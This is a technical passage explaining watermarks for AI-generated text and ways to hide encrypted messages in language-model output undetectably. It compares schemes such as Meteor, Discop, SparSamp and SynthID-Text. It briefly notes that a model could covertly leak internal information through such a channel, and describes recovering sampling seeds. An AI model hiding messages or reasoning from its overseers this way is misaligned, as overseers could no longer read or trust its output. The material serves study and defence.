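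Present-day assistants may imitate human writing poorly. Aaronson sends colleagues who suspect their students of using AI to Pangram, a detector that works without a key. According to a description of Pangram quoted by one of his readers, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest models to detect because their developers had trained them to approximate the distribution of human writing, whereas later models have developed strong tendencies of their own, which Pangram recognises. If so, a better assistant's text can be less suitable for hiding a message, because it is easier to distinguish from human writing.

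A hidden message is therefore safe only where sending model output is unremarkable. Ding and colleagues argue that it now is, because generated content is widespread online, and cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that generative AI would account for 10% of all data produced by 2025. This is rather weak support, since the warden is watching particular people, not all the world's data. A shop that already publishes AI-written product descriptions could hide a message in the next one without changing its habits, but a prisoner whose letters suddenly read like a chatbot's would attract attention even if they contained no message.

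### When the same input comes back

Even without a watermark, AI services generally pick tokens with a pseudorandom number generator because true randomness is inconvenient, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains. A watermark replaces that generator with another pseudorandom source.

However, a service would normally use fresh numbers for each request, while a pseudorandom function's outputs, by definition, only have to look random when its inputs are all different. Christ and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Aaronson's scheme appeared indistinguishable from the unmarked model only if no two outputs shared a stretch of text of a certain length. An observer can try to produce shared stretches by sending the same prompt repeatedly.

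*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that with one fixed key, even a distribution-preserving scheme makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. The argument's full conclusion is that even an observer with many outputs notices nothing, and this requires the scheme to avoid reusing inputs. The running total of surprisal is meant to prevent that reuse.

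### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026 the argument set off a public dispute. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing (Gruber, 2026). His example was "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity", which are similar but not interchangeable. He wants a model to choose the best word at every point, within the limits of time and cost, and considers any loss of quality for a hidden mark unacceptable.

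Aaronson replied that there was no original text for the watermark to adulterate. Before sampling there was only "a cloud of probabilities", and the unmarked answer would have been one draw from it. He said bluntly that Gruber did not understand why pseudorandom choices look the same to a user as random ones. Daniel Jalkut made the case more gently in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing*, arguing that there is no "one true token", so a change in the selection is as likely to improve the text as to harm it.

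Gruber answered some of this in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026). He explained temperature correctly and agreed that text at temperature 0 is generally worse. But he believed that the watermark must make the output at least slightly worse, because its randomness serves a different purpose from ordinary randomness, which is there to improve the prose. He also pointed to Anthropic's statement that code generally carries less of the watermark because it often has to be exact, and argued that good prose has to be exact too. He said he was open to being proven wrong.

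Aaronson has the stronger argument on the technical point, provided that the scheme preserves the distribution. Each word is then as likely to be chosen as it would be without the watermark. If the model gives the exact word a probability close to 1, the watermarked system will almost always choose it, in prose as in code. If the model gives "leaped" and "jumped" similar probabilities, an unmarked system also chooses between them at random, so Gruber's complaint applies to sampling in general.

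His intuition would be right about a writer who always produced the same text. Mowshowitz, who defends the watermark, concedes that marking a deterministic model's output would necessarily make the text at least marginally worse. The same is true of marking a person's finished essay by changing its words.

### Schemes that shift the probabilities

Gruber's objection also holds for the real family of watermarks he described. In his account, a key divides the possible next words into a green list and a red list, and the model becomes slightly more likely to pick a green word, like a coin weighted 51 to 49. One of Aaronson's readers noticed that the essay Gruber recommended as an explanation demonstrates this kind of scheme.

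Suppose that the scheme doubles the weight of green words and then rescales, and that "overcast" and "cloudy" are green. The probability of "overcast" rises from 0.30 to 0.44 and that of "grey" falls from 0.50 to 0.37, so "overcast" replaces "grey" as the most likely word. The effect persists when the green list varies. Suppose two words have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and one of them is green, with an equal chance for each. The likelier word has probability 0.947 when it is green and 0.818 when it is red, an average of 0.883. Across keys, the scheme systematically picks the less likely word more often than the unmarked model would, so Jalkut's point that a change is as likely to help as to harm does not cover this case.

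Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of the randomness and uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. But SynthID-Text can run in two configurations. One preserves the distribution of each answer, while the other distorts it to strengthen the signal. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic can check which configuration Claude uses, or at what strength.

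They tested the public version of SynthID-Text, in its distribution-preserving configuration, on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 prompts, they compared a marked answer with an unmarked one, and also compared two unmarked answers that differed only in the random seed. In prose, the watermark made no more difference than a change of seed. An AI judge preferred the marked answers 50.1% of the time for one model and 51.5% for the other, counting ties as half.

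On coding tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 61.4% to 61.8% on Gemma but fell from 63.8% to 60.7% on Llama. Chance does not easily explain the drop on Llama. The drop does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the guarantee for a single answer averages over keys, and any particular key may make results on a set of problems somewhat better or worse. But it means that a distribution-preserving scheme with a fixed key can have measurable effects over many answers, which an undetectable scheme could not.

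Gruber also raised an objection that no proof about distributions can answer. Even if the watermark doesn't harm the prose, he opposes marks that providers apply without users' knowledge and that only the provider can check. Anthropic promised in August to offer a detection service. Stellman (2026) reported on November 20, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still had no way to test a text for Claude's mark.

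## Hiding messages when sender and receiver share the model

A data compressor gives common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. If it does this perfectly, its output looks like random bits. Running the decompressor on random bits should therefore produce symbols with their original frequencies. An encrypted message also looks random, so a sender can hide it by decompressing it into text, using a code based on a language model's next-token distributions. The receiver compresses the text with the same code and decrypts the resulting bits.

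*SparSamp* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Ross Anderson, who suggested that perfect compression would make perfect steganography possible. According to Ding and colleagues, Le proposed the first such scheme based on arithmetic coding, which needs an explicit distribution.

### Codes made of whole bits

Suppose the next token is "grey" with probability 1/2, "overcast" with probability 1/4 and "gloomy" with probability 1/4. A compressor would give them the codes 0, 10 and 11. To hide a message, the sender reads its encrypted bits from the left and writes the word whose code matches. Random bits begin with 0 half the time and with 10 or 11 a quarter of the time each, so the words appear with exactly the model's probabilities. Each token carries an average of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits, which is the entropy of the choice.

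The example works because every probability is a power of one half. If token A has probability 0.7 and token B has 0.3, the only sensible whole-bit code is 0 for A and 1 for B, so random bits pick each token half the time. A warden who expects about 70 As in a hundred choices will see about 50. By Cachin's measure, each token leaks 0.12 bits.

A whole-bit code distorts the model's probabilities most where the model is most certain. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about contaminated water that has reached the word "Escherichia". The model gives "coli" a probability of 99.5%, but a whole-bit code picks it only half the time and picks rare alternatives the other half.

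### Treating the message as one number

Arithmetic coding treats the encrypted message as a single number instead of assigning each token its own code. The sender puts a binary point in front of the encrypted bits to get a number between 0 and 1. For example, the bits 1110011… stand for about 0.9. If tokens A and B have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at every step, A gets the interval from 0 to 0.7 and B the interval from 0.7 to 1. The number 0.9 lies in B's interval, so the sender writes B, then divides that interval in the same proportions. The number now falls between 0.7 and 0.91, so the next token is A. After a third division it falls between 0.847 and 0.91, so the third token is B.

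The receiver has the same model and can narrow the line to the same stretch. Every number between 0.847 and 0.91 begins with the binary digits 11, so the receiver has recovered two bits. The third bit depends on which side of 0.875 the number lies, and later tokens will determine it. The width of the stretch is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so over a long message each token conveys about as many bits as its surprisal.

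A small distortion remains because a message of *l* bits can take only 2<sup>*l*</sup> values. In an example by Yan and Murawaki with 16-bit messages, a token with probability 0.65 covers 42,599 of the 65,536 values, which makes its actual probability 0.650009. The error grows as fewer values remain in the stretch. Padding the message reduces the error, but Ding and colleagues object that the error then shrinks with message length, while the formal definition of security requires it to shrink with key length.

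### Fresh randomness for every token

*Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) presents a scheme for censored networks that uses language models as samplers. It is designed to handle passages such as "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", where the next word is almost certainly "Rex". Rejection sampling gets stuck there if "Rex" maps to the wrong bit. Meteor instead lets the number of hidden bits rise and fall with the entropy of the next word.

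For each token, the sender takes the next message bits, often 32 or 64, and combines them with a fresh pseudorandom mask that the receiver can also compute. The result, read as a binary number between 0 and 1, selects the token whose stretch of the line contains it. The receiver looks up that stretch, keeps the leading binary digits that all the numbers in it share, and removes the mask to recover the message bits. If a token such as "Rex" covers nearly the whole line, its numbers share no leading digits, so no bits arrive and the sender tries the same bits again at the next token.

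In the weather example, "grey" (0 to 0.5) and "overcast" (0.5 to 0.8) each deliver one bit, "gloomy" (0.8 to 0.95) delivers two and "cloudy" (0.95 to 1) delivers four. The average is 1.3 bits, compared with an entropy of 1.65 bits. The average depends on the order of the words. If "overcast" came first, "grey" would run from 0.3 to 0.8, straddle the midpoint and deliver no bits, and the average would fall to 0.8 bits. *Shimmer* (Bai, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing a better order raises Meteor's capacity by 20 to 25%.

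Meteor loses the rest because it starts again at every token. Arithmetic coding carries over what the receiver has partly learned, such as that the message number lies between 0.847 and 0.91, but Meteor's mask flips individual bits, which scatters that interval into separate pieces. Bai and colleagues replace the flipping with a shift, in which the sender adds a shared random number to the message number and keeps only the fractional part. The shift leaves the interval in one piece, or two if it wraps past 1, so the receiver's partial knowledge can be carried over.

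Researchers dispute whether the mask was needed. Kaptchuk and colleagues argued that arithmetic coding reuses the same message bits for several draws, which could reveal a pattern. Wang and colleagues disagree, because the coder updates the probabilities after each token. They seem to be right for a coder with unlimited precision. Once the receiver knows that the first token was B, the number is equally likely to lie anywhere in B's stretch, so the next draw is as random as the first.

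### What all perfectly secure schemes have in common

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, characterised every scheme that leaves the distribution exactly unchanged. A coupling of two distributions is a table of joint probabilities whose row totals give one distribution and whose column totals give the other. Here is a coupling of one encrypted bit with the tokens A and B:

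| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

To send 0, the sender always writes A. To send 1, the sender writes B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. A warden sees A 70% of the time, as in ordinary output.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from such a table. Any method of turning random bits into tokens defines a table with the right row totals. Its column totals are the token frequencies that the warden sees, and they match the model's probabilities exactly when the table is a coupling.

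Their second theorem identifies the most efficient scheme. The information that a token carries about the message is H(message) + H(token) − H(pair), where H(pair) is the entropy of the whole table. A perfectly secure scheme cannot change the first two terms, so it carries the most information when the table has the lowest possible entropy. For the table above this gives 1 + 0.881 − 1.485, or about 0.40 bits. A table in which bit and token are independent would also be perfectly secure but would carry nothing. (The theorems assume truly random encrypted bits. If the encryption uses a short key, the guarantee is only computational.)

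One token is rarely enough to determine a bit. A receiver who sees A, for example, can infer only that 0 is more likely than 1, by five to two. The practical algorithm, iMEC, therefore works with blocks of 10 to 20 bits and keeps a running probability for every possible value of each block. At each token, it couples the block whose value is most uncertain with the next-token distribution. At the end, the receiver chooses the most probable value for each block. Finding the lowest-entropy table is computationally hard in general, but fast methods find one whose entropy is within one bit of the minimum, while keeping the row and column totals exact.

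Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found iMEC generally more efficient than arithmetic coding and Meteor in their own tests with GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. Later tests on larger vocabularies were less favourable. In *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, Pang and Bai (2025) adapted iMEC to Llama-3 and measured 5.9 seconds per token, compared with 0.03 for ordinary sampling. On question-answering prompts, the receiver recovered only 84% of the bits correctly, while guessing would get 50% right.

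### Turning the circle

Ding and colleagues' scheme, Discop, keeps the distribution exact by a simpler method. Each token gets an arc on a circle of circumference 1, with length equal to the token's probability. Sender and receiver share a pseudorandom number *r* between 0 and 1. The sender writes the token at position *r* to send 0, or the token half a circle further on to send 1. Both positions are uniformly random, so each token keeps its probability whatever the message is.

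A token can carry a hidden bit only if the two positions hold different tokens. With arcs of 0.7 and 0.3, this happens for 60% of the values of *r*, so the average is 0.6 bits per token, compared with an entropy of 0.88 bits. The receiver also knows when both positions hold the same token, and expects no bit then. To hide more bits per token, Discop can arrange the vocabulary as a tree of two-way choices and apply the method at each fork.

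Wang and colleagues' SparSamp places a whole block of message bits on the circle at once. For an 8-bit block, it spaces the 256 possible values evenly and rotates them all by the shared random number. The sender writes the token on which the true value lands. If that token is A, about 179 values remain possible, and for the next token both sides spread these around the circle again, further apart than before. They continue until one value is left. Counting the remaining values takes two arithmetic operations, however large the vocabulary is, so SparSamp hardly slows down the model. It wastes significant capacity only at the end of each block, when a token may have room for more bits than are left.

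Yan and Murawaki avoid that loss by treating the entire message as one block. Their scheme uses range coding, a form of arithmetic coding that represents the message as a whole number from 0 up to 2<sup>*l*</sup>. Before each token, the scheme shifts this number within its current range by a shared random amount, wrapping around at the end. The number is then equally likely to be anywhere in the range, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. The receiver narrows the same ranges and undoes the shifts from the last token back to the first. Sender and receiver must agree on the message length in advance, and the receiver can read the message only after the last token arrives.

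### How the rates compare

Yan and Murawaki ran these schemes on GPT-2, hiding 128 random bits in continuations of 1,000 different openings. The entropy was about 5.9 bits per token. The last column gives the average relative entropy between the scheme's distribution and the model's.

| Scheme | Bits per token | Share of entropy used | Bits per second | Distortion (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
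| Arithmetic coding | 5.86 | 99.8% | 1,025 | 0.002 |
| Meteor | 4.17 | 72.0% | 950 | 0.042 |
| Meteor, reordered | 4.77 | 82.1% | 25 | 0.041 |
| iMEC | 4.16 | 71.4% | 27 | 0 |
| Discop | 2.31 | 39.3% | 218 | 0 |
| Discop with tree | 5.58 | 95.2% | 44 | 0 |
| SparSamp | 5.74 | 96.8% | 1,268 | 0 |
| Rotation range coding | 5.93 | 99.98% | 1,555 | 0 |

The zeros follow from proofs. Meteor's distortion adds up to about 4 bits over a hundred tokens, far more than 32-bit numbers alone would cause. Wang and colleagues attribute such distortion to Meteor's truncation of the probabilities. Speeds depend on the hardware, and Wang and colleagues measured 755 bits per second for SparSamp on GPT-2. Yan and Murawaki support the near-total use of entropy by rotation range coding with measurements and an informal argument, but no rigorous proof.

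Knowing the explicit distribution greatly reduces the number of draws a sender needs. Rotation range coding hides 128 bits in about 22 tokens, with one draw per token, and takes less than a tenth of a second. A sender who could only draw samples would need around 60 draws per token to hide 5.9 bits in each, and the lower bound of Dedić and colleagues rules out an average much below 11 draws.

Present-day assistants leave much less room for hidden messages than GPT-2, which is a raw text predictor. In Pang and Bai's tests, Llama-3 answered questions with an entropy of only about 0.7 bits per token. SparSamp hid 0.57 bits per token in those answers, so a 128-bit message would take about 224 tokens.

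### An interface that accepts a seed

Pang and Bai's own scheme does not need the probabilities. It works with any programming interface that accepts a seed (the number that starts a random number generator) and returns the same token whenever it receives the same seed and text. It resembles Hopper and colleagues' system for an active warden, in which each value of a bit has one candidate document.

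Pang and Bai extend the two candidates to a list. The sender derives a seed from the key for every possible value of the next few message bits and samples a token from the model with each seed. Suppose the seeds for 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "gloomy", and the message begins with 10. The sender writes "grey". The receiver samples the same four tokens and learns that the message begins with 00 or 10. Both sides keep these two candidates and sample new tokens for them at the next step. When the list gets too short, they replace each candidate with two longer ones, one with a 0 added at the end and one with a 1, to cover the next message bit.

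The output keeps the model's exact distribution because each candidate's token is drawn independently from the model and the encrypted message determines a random choice among the candidates. With lists of up to 512 candidates, the scheme hid 0.66 bits per token on Llama-3, about 93% of the entropy. This was more than any of the schemes that read the model's probabilities directly hid in the same test.

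The scheme took no longer than ordinary sampling, probably because a locally run model computes the distribution once and can then draw from it hundreds of times with little extra computation. A customer of a hosted service, however, might have to make up to 512 requests for every token. Pang and Bai note that providers such as OpenAI promise only their "best effort" to return the same output for the same seed. They consider the scheme most reliable when users run the model themselves, in which case the probabilities are usually available anyway.

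### What the receiver has to reproduce

All of these schemes need the receiver to repeat the sender's computation, and each part of it can go wrong.

The sender and receiver must use the same model, sampling settings and prompt. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* that this is difficult on a public forum, where the conversation that serves as the prompt keeps changing. If the receiver's copy of the conversation differs from the sender's, the model computes different distributions and the message is generally lost. They add that two people who control their conversation well enough to prevent this could often just use encryption.

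The sender's and receiver's arithmetic must also match. Computers round the numbers inside a model, and different machines or workloads can round them differently. In arithmetic coding, an error of one part in a hundred million in the first token's probability can shift the edges of all later stretches by a similar amount, leaving the message uncertain from about the 27th bit onwards. Yan and Murawaki used high-precision decimal software in their coder and warn that the receiver may otherwise extract the wrong message. The software removes rounding errors from the coding step but not from the model.

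Even on identical machines, the receiver may recover the wrong tokens, because the sender transmits text and the receiver must split it into tokens again. The model may have written "Hello" as "Hell" followed by "o", while the receiver's software reads it as one token. A single mismatch can make an exact decoder fail. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured these mismatches with six open models. Answers averaged 570 to 760 tokens, depending on the subject, and turning the receiver's version into the original took an average of one to four token edits. SparSamp can detect an ambiguity before it extracts a segment of the message, which helps the receiver try other ways of splitting the text.

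For the same reason, these schemes offer little protection from an active warden. Changing one word changes the distributions for everything after it.

### Reading a message without the prompt

Bai, Yang and colleagues consider a receiver who cannot run the model and sees only part of the text, like a prisoner who overhears part of a conversation outside the cell. Their sender reduces each token to a series of choices between two symbols, *a* and *b*, and hides a bit by placing either *a* or *b* first on the line from which a random number selects a symbol. The receiver knows the random numbers but not the probabilities. A small random number makes the first symbol on the line more likely to be selected, so over many choices the receiver can tell which symbol the sender placed first, or that the text contains no message. The method still works when a small part of the text is randomly replaced.

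*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) extends the watermark by Christ and colleagues to carry a message. The watermark's detector computes a score from the key and the text alone. The average score per token is a known constant for unrelated text, and is higher for text generated with the key by an amount proportional to the entropy. The simplest extension would be to use a different key for each possible message and have the receiver try them all, but this would take 2<sup>ℓ</sup> keys for an ℓ-bit message, and each additional key would add another chance of a false alarm.

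Zamir instead hides one bit at a time by including it in the input of the keyed function that supplies the random numbers. As the receiver reads the text, they keep two running scores, one assuming that the bit is 0 and the other that it is 1. The first score to cross a threshold determines the bit, and the next bit begins at that point, so a bit takes up more text where entropy is low. The sender can compute the same scores while writing, so they know which bits the receiver will decode. If the wrong score crosses first, an error-correcting code lets the sender repair the mistake later in the text.

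The scheme is undetectable in the sense of Christ and colleagues. For the receiver to recover the message, the text's total surprisal must be at least proportional to the key length, and it must be spread evenly enough that any sufficiently long run of *r* tokens has surprisal of at least about √*r*. The number of recovered bits then grows in proportion to the length of the text, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

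That constant matters in practice. Zamir's example hides the initials "OZ", encoded as 10 bits, in several paragraphs of an email written by Llama 2. If the sender and receiver share the prompt, Pang and Bai's scheme would need about 15 tokens of Llama-3's output for the same 10 bits. Zamir acknowledges that the scheme in the "OZ" example is not very robust to editing. A provider could use that scheme to secretly record a user's name, the time or the prompt in every answer. A model running offline could use it to leak internal information to anyone who later reads its output with the key.

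### Finding the seed of an ordinary text

The proofs assume that no efficient test can distinguish the shared random numbers from truly random ones. Mächtle and colleagues showed that the generators in common software do not satisfy this assumption. They used llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, which picks tokens with a generator started from a 32-bit seed. There are only about 4.3 billion such seeds, and a graphics processor can try them all.

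An observer who knows the prompt can work out from each token the interval in which the random number must have fallen, and discard every seed that gives a number outside it. Mächtle and colleagues generated 750 texts of up to 500 tokens and found the correct seed for 84.5% of them. Successful searches took 34 seconds on average. The success rate was 97% for English news stories but only 57% for computer code, where many tokens are nearly certain and so rule out few seeds.

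They did not have the prompt, so they ran the model with an empty one. The resulting stretches overlapped the true ones by about two thirds on average, so even the correct seed failed to match some tokens, but it still matched far more often than the other seeds. With 600 to 800 tokens and a temperature of 1.1, they recovered the seed every time for most combinations of model and subject, though they tested at most ten texts for each. The search took about 12 seconds. It almost always failed with 100 tokens or at a temperature of 0.1.

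Mächtle and colleagues present this as a hidden channel in itself, since a sender can use a 32-bit encrypted message as the seed. It also matters for Discop and SparSamp, where the secret is the seed of a shared generator. Mächtle and colleagues find that the papers on these schemes are either unclear about whether the warden knows the prompt or don't address it. Their results suggest that keeping the prompt secret would not protect the seed, so a security proof should assume the warden knows both the model and the prompt, as the proofs for Meteor and Shimmer do.

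The experiments do not break any scheme that uses a proper cryptographic key. Trying all 128-bit keys at the same speed would take about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years. But an implementation loses the guarantee proved in its paper if it takes its random numbers from a standard generator with a 32-bit seed.

Ordinary llama.cpp output can be distinguished from ideal draws from the model, because one of 4.3 billion seeds reproduces it. Text with a message hidden in its seed has exactly the same distribution as that ordinary output, provided that ordinary users' seeds are random too. Text generated with strong cryptographic randomness matches the ideal model instead, and a search would find no seed that reproduces it. A warden who knew the prompt, and knew that everyone else used the standard software, could treat the missing seed as evidence of a hidden message.

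## Marking text by replacing the random draws with keyed ones

A watermark detector usually has the key and the text but not the model or the prompt, so the evidence has to be in the words themselves. Scott Aaronson's 2022 scheme puts it there without changing the probability of any word. Researchers call the scheme the Gumbel-max watermark, after the Gumbel distribution, which appears in an equivalent form of its sampling rule.

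Aaronson gave many talks about the scheme but never published a paper on it. He writes that Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it at OpenAI, and that the company's leaders then decided against using it, mostly because customers might leave for a competitor without a watermark. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all mark text with methods that descend from Aaronson's scheme or closely resemble it.

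### A keyed number for every candidate

Before each word, the program takes the last few tokens, called the window, and feeds them into a pseudorandom function together with the secret key. The function gives every token in the vocabulary a number *r* between 0 and 1. To anyone without the key, these look like independent random numbers. The program then writes the token with the largest value of

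*r*<sup>1/*p*</sup>

where *p* is the token's probability. Raising a number below 1 to a high power pushes it towards 0, so an unlikely token wins only if its *r* is very close to 1.

In the weather example, suppose the key gives "grey" the number 0.40, "overcast" 0.75, "gloomy" 0.60 and "cloudy" 0.90. "Cloudy" has the largest number but a probability of only 0.05, so its value is 0.90<sup>20</sup>, or 0.12. "Grey" gets 0.40<sup>2</sup> = 0.16 and "gloomy" gets 0.03. The sampler picks "overcast" because it has the highest value, 0.75<sup>3.33</sup> = 0.38.

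Over all possible keys, each token wins with exactly its own probability. For a token with probability *p*, the value *r*<sup>1/*p*</sup> is at most *x* whenever *r* is at most *x*<sup>*p*</sup>, which happens with probability *x*<sup>*p*</sup>. The probability density of the value at *x* is the derivative of this, *p* *x*<sup>*p*−1</sup>. The token wins with the value *x* if all its rivals have smaller values. The probability of that is *x* raised to the sum of the rivals' probabilities, or *x*<sup>1−*p*</sup>. Multiplying the two gives

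*p* *x*<sup>*p*−1</sup> × *x*<sup>1−*p*</sup> = *p*

The result is the same for every *x*, so adding it up from 0 to 1 gives *p*.

*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as a race. Each candidate runs a track of random length −ln *r* at speed *p*, and the program writes the first to finish. Likely words run faster, but an unlikely word can still win if its track is very short.

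### Adding up the evidence

The detector recomputes *r* for every token in the text from the key and the preceding few tokens, without the prompt or the probabilities. It then sums −ln(1 − *r*) over all the tokens, so a token with an *r* of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total and one with an *r* of 0.99 adds 4.6.

In text written without the key, *r* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The score then has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so *n* tokens give a total of about *n*, with a standard deviation of √*n*. In marked text, the tokens have won races, and winners tend to have large numbers. In a fair choice between two words, the winner is simply the word with the larger *r*, and the average of the larger of two such scores is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With *N* equally likely words it is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, which for large *N* is close to ln *N* + 0.577. (The constant 0.577, known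 as Euler's constant, turned up in Aaronson's 2022 lecture, and one of his readers recently asked where it came from.)

The same formula also applies to uneven choices. The last column of this table gives the number of choices after which the expected total is four standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

| Choice | Entropy (bits) | Average score | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
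| One certain word | 0 | 1.00 | never enough |
| Two words, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.26 | 246 |
| Two equally likely words | 1 | 1.50 | 64 |
| The four weather words | 1.65 | 1.89 | 20 |

For 64 fair choices, the expected total is 96 in marked text and 64 in unmarked text, and the standard deviation in unmarked text is 8. About one unmarked text in 4,600 reaches 96. This is more than the one in 32,000 that a bell curve would predict, because the scores have a long tail of high values.

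Tokens that the model was certain to choose add noise to the total but no signal. If 1,000 of them surround the 64 fair choices, the total still exceeds its average by 32, but the standard deviation grows from 8 to 33. A text in which one token in ten is a fair choice and the rest are certain needs 6,400 tokens, not 640, to reach four standard deviations. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, by Tsur, Long and colleagues, reports that more than 90% of language models' next-token distributions give one token a probability above one half. Some detectors therefore run a second language model over the text to estimate which tokens were nearly certain, and give those less weight.

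A detector also has to count each combination of window and token only once. If a phrase appears ten times in a text, the later copies have the same keyed numbers as the first, so adding them again would count one coincidence ten times.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the green lists that Gruber objected to. The key and the preceding token determine which tokens are green, and the detector counts the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, unmarked text should be about half green, and a large surplus indicates the watermark.

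A stronger signal requires more distortion. Suppose the program colours each word at random and doubles the weight of green words. In a fair choice between two words, the chosen word is then green 58% of the time, so it takes 576 such choices to reach a surplus of four standard deviations. If the program instead took a green word whenever one was available, it would need only 64 fair choices, the same as Aaronson's scheme. But in a choice between words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the likelier word would then appear only 70% of the time, averaged over keys.

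The damage is worst where the model is nearly certain. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) points out that it is hard to pick green tokens there without disrupting the text. Some versions mark only high-entropy tokens, but their detectors need the original model to find those tokens, which is slow and risks leaking the model.

Green lists have one practical advantage over Aaronson's scheme. The program still draws each word at random after adjusting the probabilities, so two answers to the same prompt can differ.

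### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google uses for Gemini and Anthropic for Claude, picks each token through a knockout tournament. The program draws a large number of candidates from the model's next-token distribution, so likely tokens appear many times. For each round, it uses the key and the four preceding tokens to compute a new random-looking mark of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. Candidates meet in pairs, the one with the higher mark advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The last one left becomes the next token. The basic detector recomputes the marks for each token in the text and averages them. The average is about one half in unwatermarked text and higher in watermarked text.

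Google DeepMind's paper used 30 rounds, which would take 2<sup>30</sup> candidates, or about a billion, for each word. The program gets the same result by adjusting the probabilities directly. After one round, a word with probability *p* and mark *g* has the probability

*p* × (1 + *g* − *G*)

where *G* is the total probability of the words marked 1. If "overcast" and "cloudy" have the mark 1, then *G* is 0.35. The probability of "overcast" rises from 0.30 to 0.495, and that of "grey" falls from 0.50 to 0.325. Each further round repeats the calculation with new marks. This is why Google describes the public version as a "logits processor", a component that changes the model's scores for each token before the draw.

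The probabilities therefore change for any particular key. But *g* and *G* both average one half over keys, so in this non-distortionary setting the factor in brackets averages 1 and every word keeps its original probability on average.

The distortionary setting has more than two candidates in each match. With three, the words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 no longer keep their frequencies. The likelier word wins with probability 0.999 if it alone has the mark 1, 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 0.729 if only the other word does, and 0.9 if the marks are equal. The average is 0.882 instead of 0.9. In exchange, each round leaves a stronger signal.

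Google DeepMind tested the watermark on about 20 million Gemini responses, marking some of them and comparing how often users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Anthropic reports that the ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and that people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that the watermark does not bother users. But we can learn little from it about whether someone deliberately looking for the watermark could find it, since hardly any user sends the same prompt twice and compares the answers.

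### What a repeated context gives away

A user can detect Aaronson's original scheme by sending the same prompt twice and comparing the answers. The first window is the same both times, so the keyed numbers are the same, and so is the first word. The second window is then also the same, and this continues until the end, so the two answers are identical. If the prompt leaves room for a hundred fair two-way choices, an unmarked model would produce the same answer twice with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>.

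Small changes to the prompt do not fix this, because the window covers only a few tokens. Someone could write ten prompts with different introductions that all end with the same request for a random digit. If the model gives each digit a probability of one tenth every time, the keyed numbers decide the result, and all ten answers contain the same digit.

The repetition also happens within a single answer. If the same window occurs twice, with the same two equally likely next words, an unmarked model picks the same word both times half the time, but the keyed scheme always does. Each word still has probability one half, averaged over keys, but the two choices are no longer independent. Sander and colleagues therefore distinguish schemes that preserve the distribution of each token from those that preserve the distribution of a whole answer. The difference matters most in code and long chains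 of reasoning, where windows often recur.

SynthID-Text deals with this by using ordinary random draws whenever a window has already occurred in the same answer. This preserves the model's output distribution for a single answer, but two requests with the same prompt still start from the same keyed numbers. Avoiding that requires a delayed start like the one Christ and colleagues use.

A company may care about the repetition even if it does not mind people noticing the watermark. A user who presses "regenerate" wants a different answer, and researchers who generate many solutions to one problem need them to vary.

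### textGrain and the price of variety

OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, lets the key influence each choice without determining it. Xiang Li, first author on its technical report, explained the idea to a Chinese science newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose the model gives "warm" and "cold" equal probabilities. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Each word still appears half the time when averaged over keys, and both words remain possible with any one key.

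A table like the couplings used for hidden messages shows how this works. The columns stand for the two kinds of key:

| | Key prefers "warm" | Key prefers "cold" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warm" | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| "cold" | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The row totals match the model's probabilities, so the scheme is distribution-preserving. Knowing the column reduces uncertainty about the word from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so the key removes 12% of the entropy. This share is textGrain's central setting, the entropy budget β. At β = 0, the key has no influence and so leaves no signal.

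The full scheme has more rows and columns. The key and the window sort the vocabulary into a fixed number of blocks and fill a table with random values, one row for each block and one column for each of *m* keyed states. An algorithm then finds the coupling between blocks and columns that gives the highest average value, subject to

D(coupling ‖ independent table) ≤ β × H(token)

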